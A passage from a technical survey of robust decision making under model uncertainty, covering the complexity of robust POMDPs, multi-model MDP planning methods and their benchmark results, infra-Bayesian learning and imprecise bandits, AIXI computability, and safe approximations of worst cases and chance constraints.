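The fourth kind of process in the table resembles sailing with a position fix only in clear weather. If the sailor knows how likely a fix is at each place, a best plan needs only the last fix, its time and the current time, so it is short enough to guess and check. The problem becomes PSPACE-complete if several environments assign different probabilities to a fix, even if the signals possible in each state are the same in every environment. The proof uses one environment for each clause of a logical formula. At various points the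 decision maker has to call a fair coin after it lands. In environment $i$, she usually sees the coin if the latest variable setting made clause $i$ true, and usually doesn't otherwise. To have a good chance of seeing a coin in every environment, she has to satisfy every clause.

If a fix is equally likely everywhere and only that one probability is uncertain (but never zero or one), the problem is back in NP. Making a fix more likely can't reduce the return, so the worst case is the environment where a fix is least likely, and the planner only has to solve that one.

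The shuffled-label and coin proofs use as many environments as the formula has clauses, so they don't establish PSPACE-hardness for only two or three environments. The NP-hardness that Grand-Clément reports for two MDPs still applies in those cases.

### Randomising with and without memory

A policy that reacts to the whole history may be too large to store. A memoryless policy chooses each action using only the latest signal and the current time. For a single POMDP, some best memoryless policy doesn't randomise, so a computer can guess it and check its return. Finding it is NP-complete. Bovy and colleagues prove that with several environments, the problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, a class that lies between NP and PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can translate into asking whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution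 in real numbers.

The difficulty comes from forgetting the result of a random draw, which prevents the decision maker from randomising over whole plans. The resulting loss can be large. Suppose she makes two moves without observing anything. The payoff is 1 for "left, left" in environment 1, 2 for "right, right" in environment 2, and 0 otherwise. If she can remember a single draw, she chooses "left, left" with probability 2/3 and "right, right" otherwise, which gives an expected payoff of 2/3 in both environments.

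If she can't remember the draw, let $x$ and $y$ be her separate probabilities of going left at the first and second moves. Her guarantee is

$$\min\{\,xy,\ \ 2(1-x)(1-y)\,\},$$

which is highest at $x=y=2-\sqrt2\approx0.586$ and comes to $6-4\sqrt2\approx0.343$. Forgetting the draw has nearly halved the guarantee. It has also replaced a linear program and a simple fraction with a product of unknowns and an irrational number. With more moves the products grow longer. A Bayesian doesn't face this difficulty, because for any prior either "left, left" or "right, right" is already a best plan.

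Bovy and colleagues treat each time step as a member of a team playing against an opponent who picks the environment. The team's members can't coordinate their random choices. Earlier work had shown that finding the best strategy for such a team is hard for the existential theory of the reals, even with two members.

In blind problems, a modest amount of memory removes this difficulty. The best policy draws one of at most $n$ action lists, so a decision maker who keeps track of the time only needs to remember which list was drawn, a number from 1 to $n$. For 100 environments, this takes seven bits. Finding the best policy is then NP-complete, as it is with unlimited memory. If the number she can remember may be capped at a fixed fraction of $n$, even 99 per cent, the problem is again complete for the existential theory of the reals.

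This doesn't carry over to problems with signals, because she may need all $n$ memory states to remember what she has seen, leaving none to store the draw. Bovy and colleagues leave open whether some larger amount of memory would always put the general problem in NP.

### Plans without a deadline

All these results assume a fixed number of steps. Without a limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable whether some policy for a single, fully specified POMDP reaches a given expected return. The robust problem includes this problem as a special case, so it is undecidable too, and neither rule has a computational advantage.

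*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) studies a different robust problem, in which the environment can choose new transition probabilities at every step. The problem is decidable and PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is fixed, but undecidable for total reward and for long-run average reward when it is not.

Discounting allows good approximations. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after step 132 adds less than 0.00001 to the return. The planner can solve the 132-step problem and ignore the rest, or use a longer cut-off for more accuracy. But Latha and colleagues show that it is undecidable whether the expected discounted value exceeds a given threshold. Longer and longer calculations eventually settle the question unless the value equals the threshold exactly, and no algorithm can recognise every such tie. The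 undecidability matters little to a planner who would accept an error of 0.00001.

Some questions about plans with no time limit can be answered exactly, such as whether a plan can reach a target with probability one in every environment. A Bayesian who gives every environment positive weight and wants to reach the target with probability one faces the same problem, whatever the weights, because a weighted average of probabilities equals one only if every probability with positive weight equals one.

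For a target of this kind, she only has to keep track of which combinations of state and environment remain possible. If there are finitely many combinations, there are finitely many sets of them, so a computer can search those sets. If the right key turned only one time in ten, alternating between A and B would still open the safe eventually with probability one. She wouldn't need to know whether the chance was one in ten or one in a thousand. To be certain of opening the original safe within two steps, she can try each key once, and she doesn't need probabilities to work that out.

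Bovy and colleagues cite a 2024 algorithm that handles a broad class of probability-one goals for lists of MDPs with polynomial memory. For POMDPs in general, it is undecidable whether such a goal can be met with probability at least 0.9. They also cite work showing that this question becomes decidable if every state has some chance of being revealed. A Bayesian with the same probability-one goal benefits equally, so the problem is easier because of the goal, not the worst-case rule.

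### Methods that average over models

In *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, Su and Petrik (2024) try to avoid the cost of planning for every history by considering only policies that depend on the current state and time. Among these, they look for the policy with the highest average return over a weighted list of MDPs. Finding the best such policy is still NP-hard, a result they credit partly to Steimle and colleagues.

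The safe example shows how three approximate methods differ. Suppose the decision maker has only two tries and puts a weight of 0.9 on environment 1.

1. The simplest method averages the transition probabilities and solves the resulting MDP. It treats every try with key A as a fresh 90 per cent chance, so it chooses A twice and predicts a return of 0.945. The true average is 0.9, because if A fails once it will fail again.
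2. A method from Steimle and colleagues keeps a separate value for each environment and adds them up with the original weights. At the second try, A appears to be worth $0.9\times0.5=0.45$ and B only $0.1\times2=0.2$, so this method also chooses A twice.
3. Su and Petrik's coordinate ascent changes the weights to reflect what the current state reveals. If the safe is still closed after a try with A, environment 1 has a weight of zero. The method switches to B and raises the average return to 1.1.

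In general, let $b_{t,m}(s)$ be the probability that model $m$ is the real one and that the current policy is in state $s$ at time $t$. Let $q_{t,m}(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ there under model $m$ and then following the policy. The method replaces the action at each state and time with one that maximises

$$\sum_m b_{t,m}(s)\,q_{t,m}(s,a).$$

It then recomputes the probabilities and repeats. The return never falls from one round to the next, but the search can stop before reaching the best policy when an improvement requires changing the actions in two states at once.

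Su and Petrik also tried POMCP, a tree-search program for POMDPs. When applied to a prior over MDPs, it does a form of Bayes-adaptive planning. It draws possible environments according to their current weights, simulates what might happen in each, and simulates promising actions more often. They tested the methods on swimming against a river current (20 states and 100 models), controlling a pest (51 states and 100 models) and choosing HIV treatments (4 states, 3 treatments and 50 models).

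| Method | River: return | River: minutes | Pest: return | Pest: minutes | HIV: return, thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged model | 201 | 0.05 | −2,147 | 0.36 | 42 |
| Original weights | 203 | 0.08 | −1,915 | 0.95 | 42 |
| Coordinate ascent | 204 | 0.29 | −1,067 | 5.39 | 42 |
| Tree search | 58 | 68 | None within 900 minutes | Over 900 | 30 |
| Best policy for each model, if known | 210 | – | −882 | – | 53 |

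The last row is an upper limit that may be unattainable, because it assumes the decision maker knows the true model from the start. In the HIV problem, where returns measure the monetary benefit of treatment, averaging the models worked as well as the more careful methods. In pest control, coordinate ascent removed most of the gap between the averaged model and the upper limit. With 1,000 pest models, it returned −361 in 70 minutes, compared with −704 in 28 minutes for the averaged model.

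A policy that uses the whole history can in principle do at least as well as one that doesn't, so the tree search's low returns reflect the limits of its search. In a fifth test, on managing stock, another method that used the history beat coordinate ascent, with a return of 327 against 323. Su and Petrik also prove that in some problems, the shortfall of every policy that ignores the history grows in proportion to the number of steps, because the decision maker can't act on what she has learned.

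### Searching for a robust policy

The returns in these tests are averages over models, so a policy with a high score could still do badly in one of the models. In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) search for a policy that does well in the worst model. Their policy is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory states and assigns probabilities to the next action and the next memory state.

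1. Find the environment in which the current controller does worst.
2. Adjust the controller's probabilities slightly in the direction that most improves its return in that environment.
3. Repeat until time runs out, and keep the controller with the best worst case found so far.

An adjustment that helps in one environment can hurt in another, so the guaranteed performance may fall from one round to the next. The search is not certain to find the best controller, as with similar searches for a single POMDP.

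In one example, a robot has to cross a grid to an exit while wind sometimes pushes it south. An obstacle stands in one of three places, and the robot can detect only whether the obstacle is in its current row. Hitting the obstacle carries a penalty of 100. Each controller designed for one obstacle position hit the obstacle at least once on average when it was in at least one of the other positions. The robust controller used only two memory states to determine where the obstacle was, and its worst-case penalty was equivalent to at most a 2 per cent chance of hitting the obstacle once.

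Galesloot and colleagues report that the method can handle more than 100,000 environments. Once the controller is fixed, each environment becomes a Markov chain, a process with no choices left, and a computer can find its value by solving linear equations. Checking the chains one by one would take too long for large sets, so the method describes the shared parts of the environments only once. A verification program uses this description to find the worst environment without listing them all. The search therefore ends with a policy whose worst-case return over the whole set is known, though a better policy may exist.

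## Learning agents whose models cannot contain the whole world

The planners in the last section had a list of possible environments that included the true one. Learning theorists call this assumption realisability, and guarantees for Bayesian learners usually depend on it. It is hard to satisfy for an agent in the physical world, because a complete model of that world would take far more computation than the agent has. One response is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world and to apply the worst-case rule to the rest. Such hypotheses might take less computation to use than complete ones, but so far the theorems bound only how much reward these agents lose while they learn, not how long their computations take.

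### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the true environment a positive probability. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay, cites a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins that an agent with such a prior will eventually make predictions that match the true probabilities of what it will observe, as long as it keeps to one policy.

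Without a grain of truth, how well a Bayesian predicts depends on luck. The essay considers a Bayesian who believes that a sequence comes from a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If heads and tails in fact alternate, this probability settles at ½, which is the best prediction any coin model can make. If the sequence instead has one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the probability never settles. After 15 tosses the Bayesian gives tails a probability of 11/17, but the next 16 tosses are all heads. In this block and every later one, the prediction favours the wrong side for about the first third of the tosses.

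A richer prior would include the doubling pattern, but every predictor does badly on some sequence. For any program that computes a probability for the next bit, there is a sequence in which the next bit is always the one to which the program gives the lower probability. The program therefore never gives the actual bit a probability above one half. Computing this sequence takes barely longer than running the program, so a slightly more powerful machine elsewhere in the world could produce it.

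The underlying limit, which the essay calls "irreflexivity", is that an agent cannot hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent can do. A world exceeds this limit if it contains the agent's own hardware or other agents that try to predict the agent.

One commenter on the essay doubts that a learner always needs to run its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function labels each network with either the size of its largest group of mutually linked nodes or the size of its largest group of mutually unlinked nodes. Both numbers are NP-hard to compute. But if the learner can choose which network to ask about, it can pick one in which all $n$ nodes are linked to each other. The label is $n$ under the first function and 1 under the second, so one question identifies the function. Someone replying to the comment accepts the example but calls such cases contrived, and finds it implausible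 that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents in this position. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) describes the main idea as replacing complete hypotheses with properties of the environment that are efficient to compute. In its simplest form, the method has three steps.

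1. Each hypothesis $H_i$ is a set of environments. All its members share some regularities, and they differ in every way that the hypothesis leaves open.
2. The value of a policy under a hypothesis is its lowest expected utility over the set.
3. The agent has a prior $w$ over hypotheses and chooses the policy $d$ that maximises the weighted average of these worst cases:

$$\max_d\ \sum_i w_i\,\min_{m\in H_i}U(d,m).$$

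An agent faces a sequence of 100 bits. Before each bit, it may bet one unit at even odds or pass. Each bit in an even position is 1 with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The bits in odd positions come from a program that the agent lacks the computing power to run.

Hypothesis A sets the probability that each even bit is 1 at 0.8 and puts no constraint on the odd bits. Under A, the agent does best to bet on 1 at every even position and pass at every odd one, which earns an expected 30 units whatever the odd bits are. One number is enough to specify A, even though the 50 odd bits can form about $10^{15}$ different strings.

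A Bayesian could also use a short model, such as a coin of unknown bias for the odd bits. If the odd bits alternate between 1 and 0, he passes whenever the counts are tied and otherwise bets on the more common bit. He loses all 25 of those bets, reducing his expected total to 5. A Bayesian who was certain that the odd bits were fair coin tosses would have no reason to bet on them and could earn 30, like the robust agent. But if a winning bet paid 1.1 units, he would expect a profit from every odd bit and might lose all 50 bets. The robust agent could safely take advantage of the better odds by tossing a coin to choose each bet, provided that the bits don't depend on the tosses. So some complete models here are at least as short as the partial hypothesis, but they require a false belief about the odd bits, which the partial hypothesis doesn't.

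The prior lets the agent learn. Suppose hypothesis B agrees with A about the even bits but requires every odd bit to be 1. The agent could bet on 1 at the odd positions until it first loses. This policy gains 50 units under B and loses at most one under A, so it is worth trying if B's weight is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If the agent could bet on only one odd bit, B's weight would have to be above one half.

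*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* also describes an opponent, Omega, who can predict the agent's bets. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. Omega picks one, and a correct bet wins \$1.10 while a wrong one loses \$1. A Bayesian who treats Omega's choice as unrelated to his bets expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega asks a question that he will get wrong whenever there is one. He wins only if he would have been right about both, so his true expected result is

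$$\tfrac14\times1.10-\tfrac34\times1=-0.475.$$

An agent whose hypothesis allows any link between the answers and Omega's choice declines the bet. The Bayesian could decline too if his prior allowed the question to depend on his own future bets, an odd causal structure according to the essay. In a repeated game, he could track how often he wins, and he would soon stop betting if his prior included low rates of winning.

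### Whether partial hypotheses save computation

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that any exact description of the real world as a Markov process would have astronomically many states. They suggest that set-valued models "may be much easier to specify and learn" in rich environments. This is an argument about plausible cases, and they do not prove a theorem comparing the running times of the two kinds of agent.

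As a class of problems, the infra-Bayesian rule is at least as hard as either of the rules it combines, because it includes both as special cases. It is the Bayesian rule when every hypothesis contains one environment, and the robust rule when there is only one hypothesis. Any reduction in computation has to come from using fewer or simpler hypotheses. Even if a hypothesis is short, finding the worst case within it can still be hard. In the decision trees that Fargier and colleagues studied, a few unknown probabilities between 0 and 1 made it NP-hard even to evaluate a fixed plan. The example with the bits avoids this problem because each unknown bit affects only the bet on that bit. If the payoff depended on whether the odd bits together satisfied a logical formula, the agent might have to search through all the strings.

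Updating also adds computation. Updating every environment in the set separately is an obvious method, but adamShimi explains that it discards the information about which environments predicted the observation well and can lead the agent to abandon a good plan halfway through.

The urn from the section on decision trees shows the second fault. Let $p$ be the share of black balls and $\tfrac23-p$ the share of yellow balls. The best plan was to bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails. But after heads, an agent using the obvious update prefers red, which guarantees 0.3, to black, which guarantees 0.

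Infra-Bayesian updating keeps two things for each environment. One is a distribution scaled by the probability of what the agent has seen, here ½. The other is the value the plan would have earned if the agent had seen something else, here $\tfrac12(\tfrac23-p)$ from the yellow bet after tails. The agent then compares

$$\text{black: }\ \min_p\Big[\tfrac12p+\tfrac12\big(\tfrac23-p\big)\Big]=\tfrac13,\qquad \text{red: }\ \min_p\Big[\tfrac12\times0.3+\tfrac12\big(\tfrac23-p\big)\Big]=0.15,$$

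and keeps to the plan. A Bayesian can ignore the second term because, under a single prior, it adds the same amount to every action. The infra-Bayesian has to know what it would have earned in situations that never arose, and as adamShimi notes, the update rule doesn't provide a way to compute that. Some of the work that the partial hypotheses avoid may therefore return here.

### Learning with imprecise bandits

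The proved results concern regret. Earlier in the report, regret was the shortfall from the best policy for the true model. For these learners, it is the shortfall from a lower benchmark, the reward they could have guaranteed if they had known the correct set-valued hypothesis from the start.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a learner that chooses one option, or "arm", in each round. Each arm has a fixed but unknown set of outcome distributions. Nature may pick any distribution in the set in each round, and the pick may depend on everything that has happened so far.

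In one of her examples, a city adjusts its traffic lights daily. Residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema, through different junctions, and other drivers cross both roads. The average number of leisure trips is constant but unknown, while the split between beach and cinema may change unpredictably with the weather, the films or the lights. For a given setting, the worst split sends everyone through the junction where they wait longer, so the city gets the best worst-case result by treating both junctions alike. Ordinary bandit methods assume either that each setting has fixed average results or that the results vary in a regular way with the setting. Neither assumption holds if a small change in the lights can make drivers switch destinations abruptly.

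Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, works in cycles:

1. Keep a set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out.
2. Find the hypothesis in it that promises the highest guaranteed reward, and the arm that achieves that reward.
3. Repeat that arm until the average outcome can narrow the set substantially.
4. Remove the hypotheses that are too far from the average outcome, and start again.

The learner is thus pessimistic within each hypothesis and optimistic in choosing among them, unlike agents that act on their most pessimistic plausible model. If the predicted reward does not appear, the learner gains information that rules out hypotheses.

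Kosoy proves that regret after $N$ rounds grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt N$, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average regret per round. When a suitable gap separates the hypotheses, regret grows only with the logarithm of $N$. These bounds also depend on the number of unknown parameters and the geometry of the sets. Her analysis explicitly leaves out computational complexity. Step 3 requires finding the remaining hypothesis farthest from those consistent with the average outcome, which means maximising a convex function, the kind of task that made the two-stage problems with depots hard.

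### Robust decisions over many rounds

Appel and Kosoy treat a more general problem in which a decision can be a whole policy and an outcome can be everything that happens while the agent follows it. In their method, an estimator predicts the outcome of each possible decision, and a second program, E2D, uses the predictions to choose a lottery over decisions. The lottery balances immediate reward against information that would distinguish the remaining hypotheses.

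The estimator, called RUE, imitates a prediction market. Each hypothesis corresponds to a bettor with some wealth, and the market's odds are the agent's prediction. A bettor gains when its hypothesis is correct and the odds conflict with it. One extra bettor gains whenever the odds overstate the reward. The estimator sets the odds so that total wealth never changes. No bettor can hold more than that total, so the odds can't conflict with a true hypothesis for long.

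| Algorithm | Problem | Regret after $N$ rounds, ignoring logarithms | Running-time bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUCB (Kosoy) | Linear imprecise bandits | Proportional to $\sqrt N$ | None |
| E2D with a market-style estimator (Appel and Kosoy) | Robust linear bandits | Proportional to $\sqrt N$, with a weaker dependence on the number of parameters | None |
| E2D with a special estimator (Appel and Kosoy) | Robust MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps | Proportional to $H\sqrt{S^3AN}$ | None |

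In the last row, a round is a complete episode. Appel and Kosoy state that this algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret of the form $\sqrt N$ times a polynomial in $H$, $S$ and $A$. The problem is difficult because each decision is a policy, and with ten states, four actions and ten steps, there are $4^{100}$ deterministic policies that depend on the state and time. Appel and Kosoy mention a polynomial-time method for a related game, but it requires the learner to see the opponent's moves. In their setting, this would mean observing which distribution nature had picked.

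The previous best bound for this problem grew with $N^{2/3}$ but depended less on the number of states. If we adjust for the different scaling of rewards and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when $N$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions. The improvement may therefore matter little for a learner with a modest amount of data, although actual regret can be much lower than either bound.

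The guarantee also applies in favourable environments. Several hypotheses can be true at once, because an environment that belongs to a small set also belongs to every larger set that contains it. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret against every hypothesis achieves, on average, about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the odd bits are all 1 and some hypothesis requires this, the learner will eventually exploit the pattern.

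### Data and computing time

A learner that needs few observations can still need an impractical amount of computation. With RUE, the bound on the total estimation error over all rounds is $\ln(2n/\delta)$ for $n$ hypotheses and a failure probability of $\delta$. At $\delta=0.01$, this is about 10 for 100 hypotheses and about 75 for $2^{100}$, so the amount of data needed rises only moderately. But a direct implementation has one bettor per hypothesis, and no computer could update $2^{100}$ of them. Using a Bayesian planner to find a robust lottery led to the same imbalance. Appel and Kosoy note that their bound is close to the one for ordinary Bayesian updating, so allowing set-valued hypotheses requires little extra data at this stage.

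The shape of the sets can matter much more. Kosoy's upper bound applies to hypotheses that consist of equations, such as "trips to the beach and the cinema together average 0.6". She shows that replacing the equations with inequalities can make learning very slow, even with few parameters. For one family with arms in 21 dimensions, regret grows at least as fast as $N^{0.9}$. At that rate, halving the average shortfall takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with four times under the $\sqrt N$ bound.

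Even when learning means estimating a single probability, the robust rule can need either fewer or more observations than expected-utility maximisation. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, survives each step with probability $p=0.99$, and has a discount factor of 0.99. Its value is

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99p}\approx50.3.$$

A planner needs about 245,000 observed steps to estimate $p$ well enough that a typical sampling error changes this value by only 1 per cent. If an opponent can reduce the chance of survival from $p$ to as low as $0.95p$ at every step, the worst-case value is $1/(1-0.9405p)\approx14.5$, and about 18,400 observations give the same relative accuracy. The robust planner needs fewer because the worst case shortens the machine's life, so an error in $p$ accumulates over fewer steps.

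With a different set, the robust planner needs more data than the expected-utility planner. Suppose an accident causes a loss of 1 and has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the opponent can make any outcome up to ten times as likely. The worst expected loss is then ten times the ordinary one, and so is any error in estimating it. To estimate its own expected loss with a typical error of 0.0001, the expected-utility planner needs about 100,000 observations and the robust planner about 10 million. In both examples, computing the worst case from the estimate takes a single multiplication, so the planners differ only in how much data they need.

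### Soares's objection and Kosoy's reply

The AI researcher Nate Soares rejects the robust rule as a general rule for ideal agents. He argues that anyone who follows it behaves like a Bayesian with a strange prior, who is certain that some questions will turn out in the least favourable way. No evidence that nature is neutral would change this Bayesian's mind.

Soares adds that the rule is not reliably cautious, because it uses the worst case for only one kind of uncertainty and expected values for the rest. In one of his examples, the decision maker faces one of two boxes, each with two drawers, and doesn't know which box it is. One drawer pays \$2 or \$10, depending on the box. In the worse box, the other drawer loses \$1,000 with probability 99 per cent but has the higher expected value. The rule selects the risky drawer, although most people would take the safe one. Soares thinks caution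 belongs in the utility function, where a ruinous loss can count for more than its money value.

If the decision maker can randomise, the minimax identity supports the first part of his objection, and the strange prior is the least favourable one. But that prior depends on the decision and need not describe anyone's beliefs. For example, if the agent can bet only on 1 at an odd position, the least favourable prior makes 0 certain there, and if it can bet only on 0, the prior makes 1 certain. The agent also has to solve the robust problem, or an equivalent one, to find the prior.

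Randomising answers another of Soares's examples. A tennis match is over, and someone who doesn't know the result treats each player's probability of having won as either 0 or 1. Soares objects that under the robust rule she would refuse a bet on either player, even at a billion to one. He is right if she has to name a player herself. But if she tosses a coin to choose one, then whatever the result was, she wins with probability ½ and her expected gain on a \$1 bet is about \$500 million.

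Another reader made a similar complaint, that one might always die of a stroke within seconds. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. The agent has a prior over hypotheses, one of which can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and it can learn that this hypothesis is correct. A hypothesis under which every policy has the same worst case adds the same constant to every policy's weighted average, so it doesn't affect the choice.

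She also defends using the worst case within each hypothesis. If an agent can learn the hypotheses in its class and the true environment satisfies one of them, the agent will eventually achieve at least the expected utility that hypothesis guarantees. Reasoning from the best case would not guarantee this.

This reply answers the charge that evidence can't change the agent's mind better than it answers the rest of the objection. An agent with a suitable hypothesis stops treating a neutral part of the world as hostile, as in the example with hypotheses A and B. But someone has to choose which hypotheses to include, and the agent treats whatever those hypotheses leave open as hostile indefinitely. Soares's complaint that the rule arbitrarily divides uncertainty into two kinds still applies to that choice. The agent in the drawer example would also continue to gamble on the known odds unless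 its utility function discouraged it.

### Universal agents

Another response to missing hypotheses is to include every computable environment. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run, has a prior over all these environments that gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

Researchers use the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how far a problem is from being computable. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, each level contains the problems a computer could solve if it had an oracle for the halting problem of the level below. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops. With one such oracle, a computer can solve exactly the "limit computable" problems. For these, an ordinary program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right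 one, but it can't indicate when it has done so.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) places AIXI's exact policy within $\Delta^0_3$, which allows two layers of oracle. A version that may fall short of the best value by a small fixed amount is within $\Delta^0_2$, so it is limit computable. Both results use a recursive definition of value, which works step by step like the Bellman equation. The original iterative definition raises each upper bound by one level. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that exact AIXI is by default not limit computable, and that the recursive definition is the one that correctly maximises expected reward.

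Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply imprecise probability to this theory. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so the probabilities they assign to its possible continuations add up to less than 1. Researchers sometimes interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that total ignorance about what comes next is an equally natural interpretation. They then compute expected utility with a Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works with imprecise probabilities.

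Suppose a hypothesis gives a probability of 0.5 to a continuation worth 10 and 0.3 to one worth 4, and these are the only continuations. If the missing 0.2 means death, with a utility of zero, the expected utility is 6.2. If it means ignorance, the cautious calculation assigns it to the worse continuation and gives a value of 7. The two calculations agree when the worse continuation is also worth zero.

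Wyeth and Hutter investigate the computability of these expected utilities and recover AIXI's standard recursive value as a special case. Any method that computes all of them must therefore compute the standard value too, so the imprecise theory as a whole can't be easier to compute than the original. Imprecision saves computation only if it lets an agent leave out hypotheses, and this version of AIXI still has to average over every computable environment.

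## Why an approximate worst case can still give a valid guarantee

Most of the hardness results so far concern the exact worst case. A decision maker who only wants a guaranteed minimum can settle for a figure that is too low, and such figures are often quick to compute. Let $M$ be the set of models and $M'$ an outer approximation, meaning a larger, simpler set that contains $M$. Then for every action $a$,

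$$\min_{m\in M'}U(a,m)\ \le\ \min_{m\in M}U(a,m),$$

because adding models to a set can't raise its minimum. If $a'$ is the best action for $M'$ and guarantees $V'$ there, it also yields at least $V'$ under every model in $M$.

A search for bad models can instead underestimate how bad the worst case is, because it examines only some members of $M$. The worst model it finds may be much better than the worst one in the set. Lower bounds on $\mu$ have the same defect.

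A program can therefore stop early safely if it approaches the worst-case value from below. The dual linear program for an action's worst case does this. So do repeated sweeps of the robust Bellman equation if they start from values that are certainly too low, because each sweep raises the values but never lifts them above the true ones. The breakable machine in the section on learning agents had a worst-case value of about 14.5. Ten sweeps starting from 0 give 7.4, which the owner can rely on as a minimum, but ten sweeps starting from 100, the most the machine could ever be worth, give 56.4, which is too high to serve as a guarantee.

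### A van with two depots

When one unknown affects several states of an MDP, even computing a policy's worst-case value can be NP-hard. A natural outer approximation is the rectangular extension, which Grand-Clément defines as the smallest rectangular set that contains the original set of models. To build it, the planner collects the transition probabilities that each state can have under some model in the original set, then allows every combination of them across states.

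One of his examples, retold here with a van, shows how much this can lose. The van starts at depot 1. Each day it drives to depot 1 with an unknown probability $\lambda$ and otherwise to depot 2, wherever it spent the previous night. Its owner earns 1 whenever it ends the day at the depot where it began. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return is

$$\lambda+9\big(\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big),$$

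where the first term is for the first day and the second for all later days. The lowest value is 4.99, at $\lambda=17/36$.

The rectangular extension allows one value of $\lambda$ at depot 1 and another at depot 2. In the worst combination, the van changes depots every day and the owner earns nothing. The guaranteed return is therefore 0, which is valid but 4.99 below the true worst case. Checking only $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$ would give returns of 9 and 10, and so a worst case of 9, which is too high.

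Suppose the owner can instead lease out the van for a guaranteed total of 3. An owner who relies on the extension takes the lease and gives up a guaranteed 4.99. If the lease pays 6, an owner who relies on the incomplete search turns it down, believing that the van will bring in at least 9, when only 4.99 is guaranteed. Both owners choose badly, but only the second can end up with less than the minimum they calculated.

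The owner can improve the safe bound by splitting the range of $\lambda$ into pieces and computing a separate extension for each. The true $\lambda$ lies in one of the pieces, so the lowest result is still a valid guarantee. Two pieces raise the bound from 0 to 3.10, which shows that keeping the van is better than a lease for 3. Ten pieces give 4.50 and a hundred give 4.94.

This doesn't remove the NP-hardness, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Grand-Clément proves hardness for a problem that amounts to giving the van many depots. Some pairs of depots are neighbours, and the owner earns 1 unless the van moves to a neighbour. The next depot again comes from a single unknown distribution, whatever the current depot. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the worst distribution is uniform over the largest group of depots that are all neighbours of each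 other. If the group has $k$ members, the van stays put with probability $1/k$, which is also the owner's average daily income after the first day. Computing the worst case therefore gives the size of the largest such group, which is NP-hard to find. Solving the extension doesn't require finding this group. If every depot has a neighbour, the van can move to one every day, and the guarantee is 0 again.

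Sometimes the extension leaves the worst case unchanged. If the owner earned 1 for every night at depot 1, wherever the van went next, driving to depot 2 would be the worst move from either depot, and a single value of $\lambda$ would produce that move from both. Grand-Clément shows that this holds whenever the states and actions mix a few unknown distributions in known proportions, each distribution can vary separately, and rewards depend only on the current state and action.

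### Limits on the probability of failure

Many planners accept a small risk of failure instead of preparing for every outcome. A chance constraint requires a plan to succeed with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Checking whether a plan meets this requirement can be hard even for a single linear inequality whose coefficients are uniformly distributed in a box. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) cites a proof that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the probability of violating such an inequality in time polynomial in the number of coefficients and the number of correct digits.

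Some methods replace a chance constraint with a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Every plan that meets the stricter condition also meets the chance constraint, but some plans that meet the chance constraint fail the stricter condition. Nemirovski (2011), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, calls this a safe approximation. The error is again on the cautious side, but here it comes from ruling out acceptable plans instead of adding models.

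The truck from the section on one-off plans shows how such a condition arises. It carries 100 goods, and the weight of each differs from its planned value by $\xi_j$, which lies between −1 and 1 kilogram. The deviations are independent and symmetric, meaning that positive and negative values of the same size are equally likely. Let $G$ be the spare capacity. For any $s>0$,

$$P\Big(\sum_j\xi_j>G\Big)\ \le\ \mathbb E\Big[e^{s(\sum_j\xi_j-G)}\Big]\ =\ e^{-sG}\prod_j\mathbb E\big[e^{s\xi_j}\big]\ \le\ e^{-sG+ns^2/2}.$$

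The first step holds because the exponential is never negative and exceeds 1 whenever the truck is overloaded. Because the deviations are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and by symmetry each average is at most $e^{s^2/2}$. Choosing $s=G/n$ gives $e^{-G^2/(2n)}$, the bound Bertsimas and Sim proved for their budget, including when the deviations differ in size.

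Setting the bound to 1 per cent gives $G\approx30.3$, so the planner reserves about 30 kilograms, compared with 100 to cover the worst outcome. If each deviation is exactly 1 kilogram up or down, the true risk with this reserve is about 0.09 per cent. In that case 24 kilograms would have kept the risk below 1 per cent, so using the easily calculated bound gives up about 6 kilograms of cargo.

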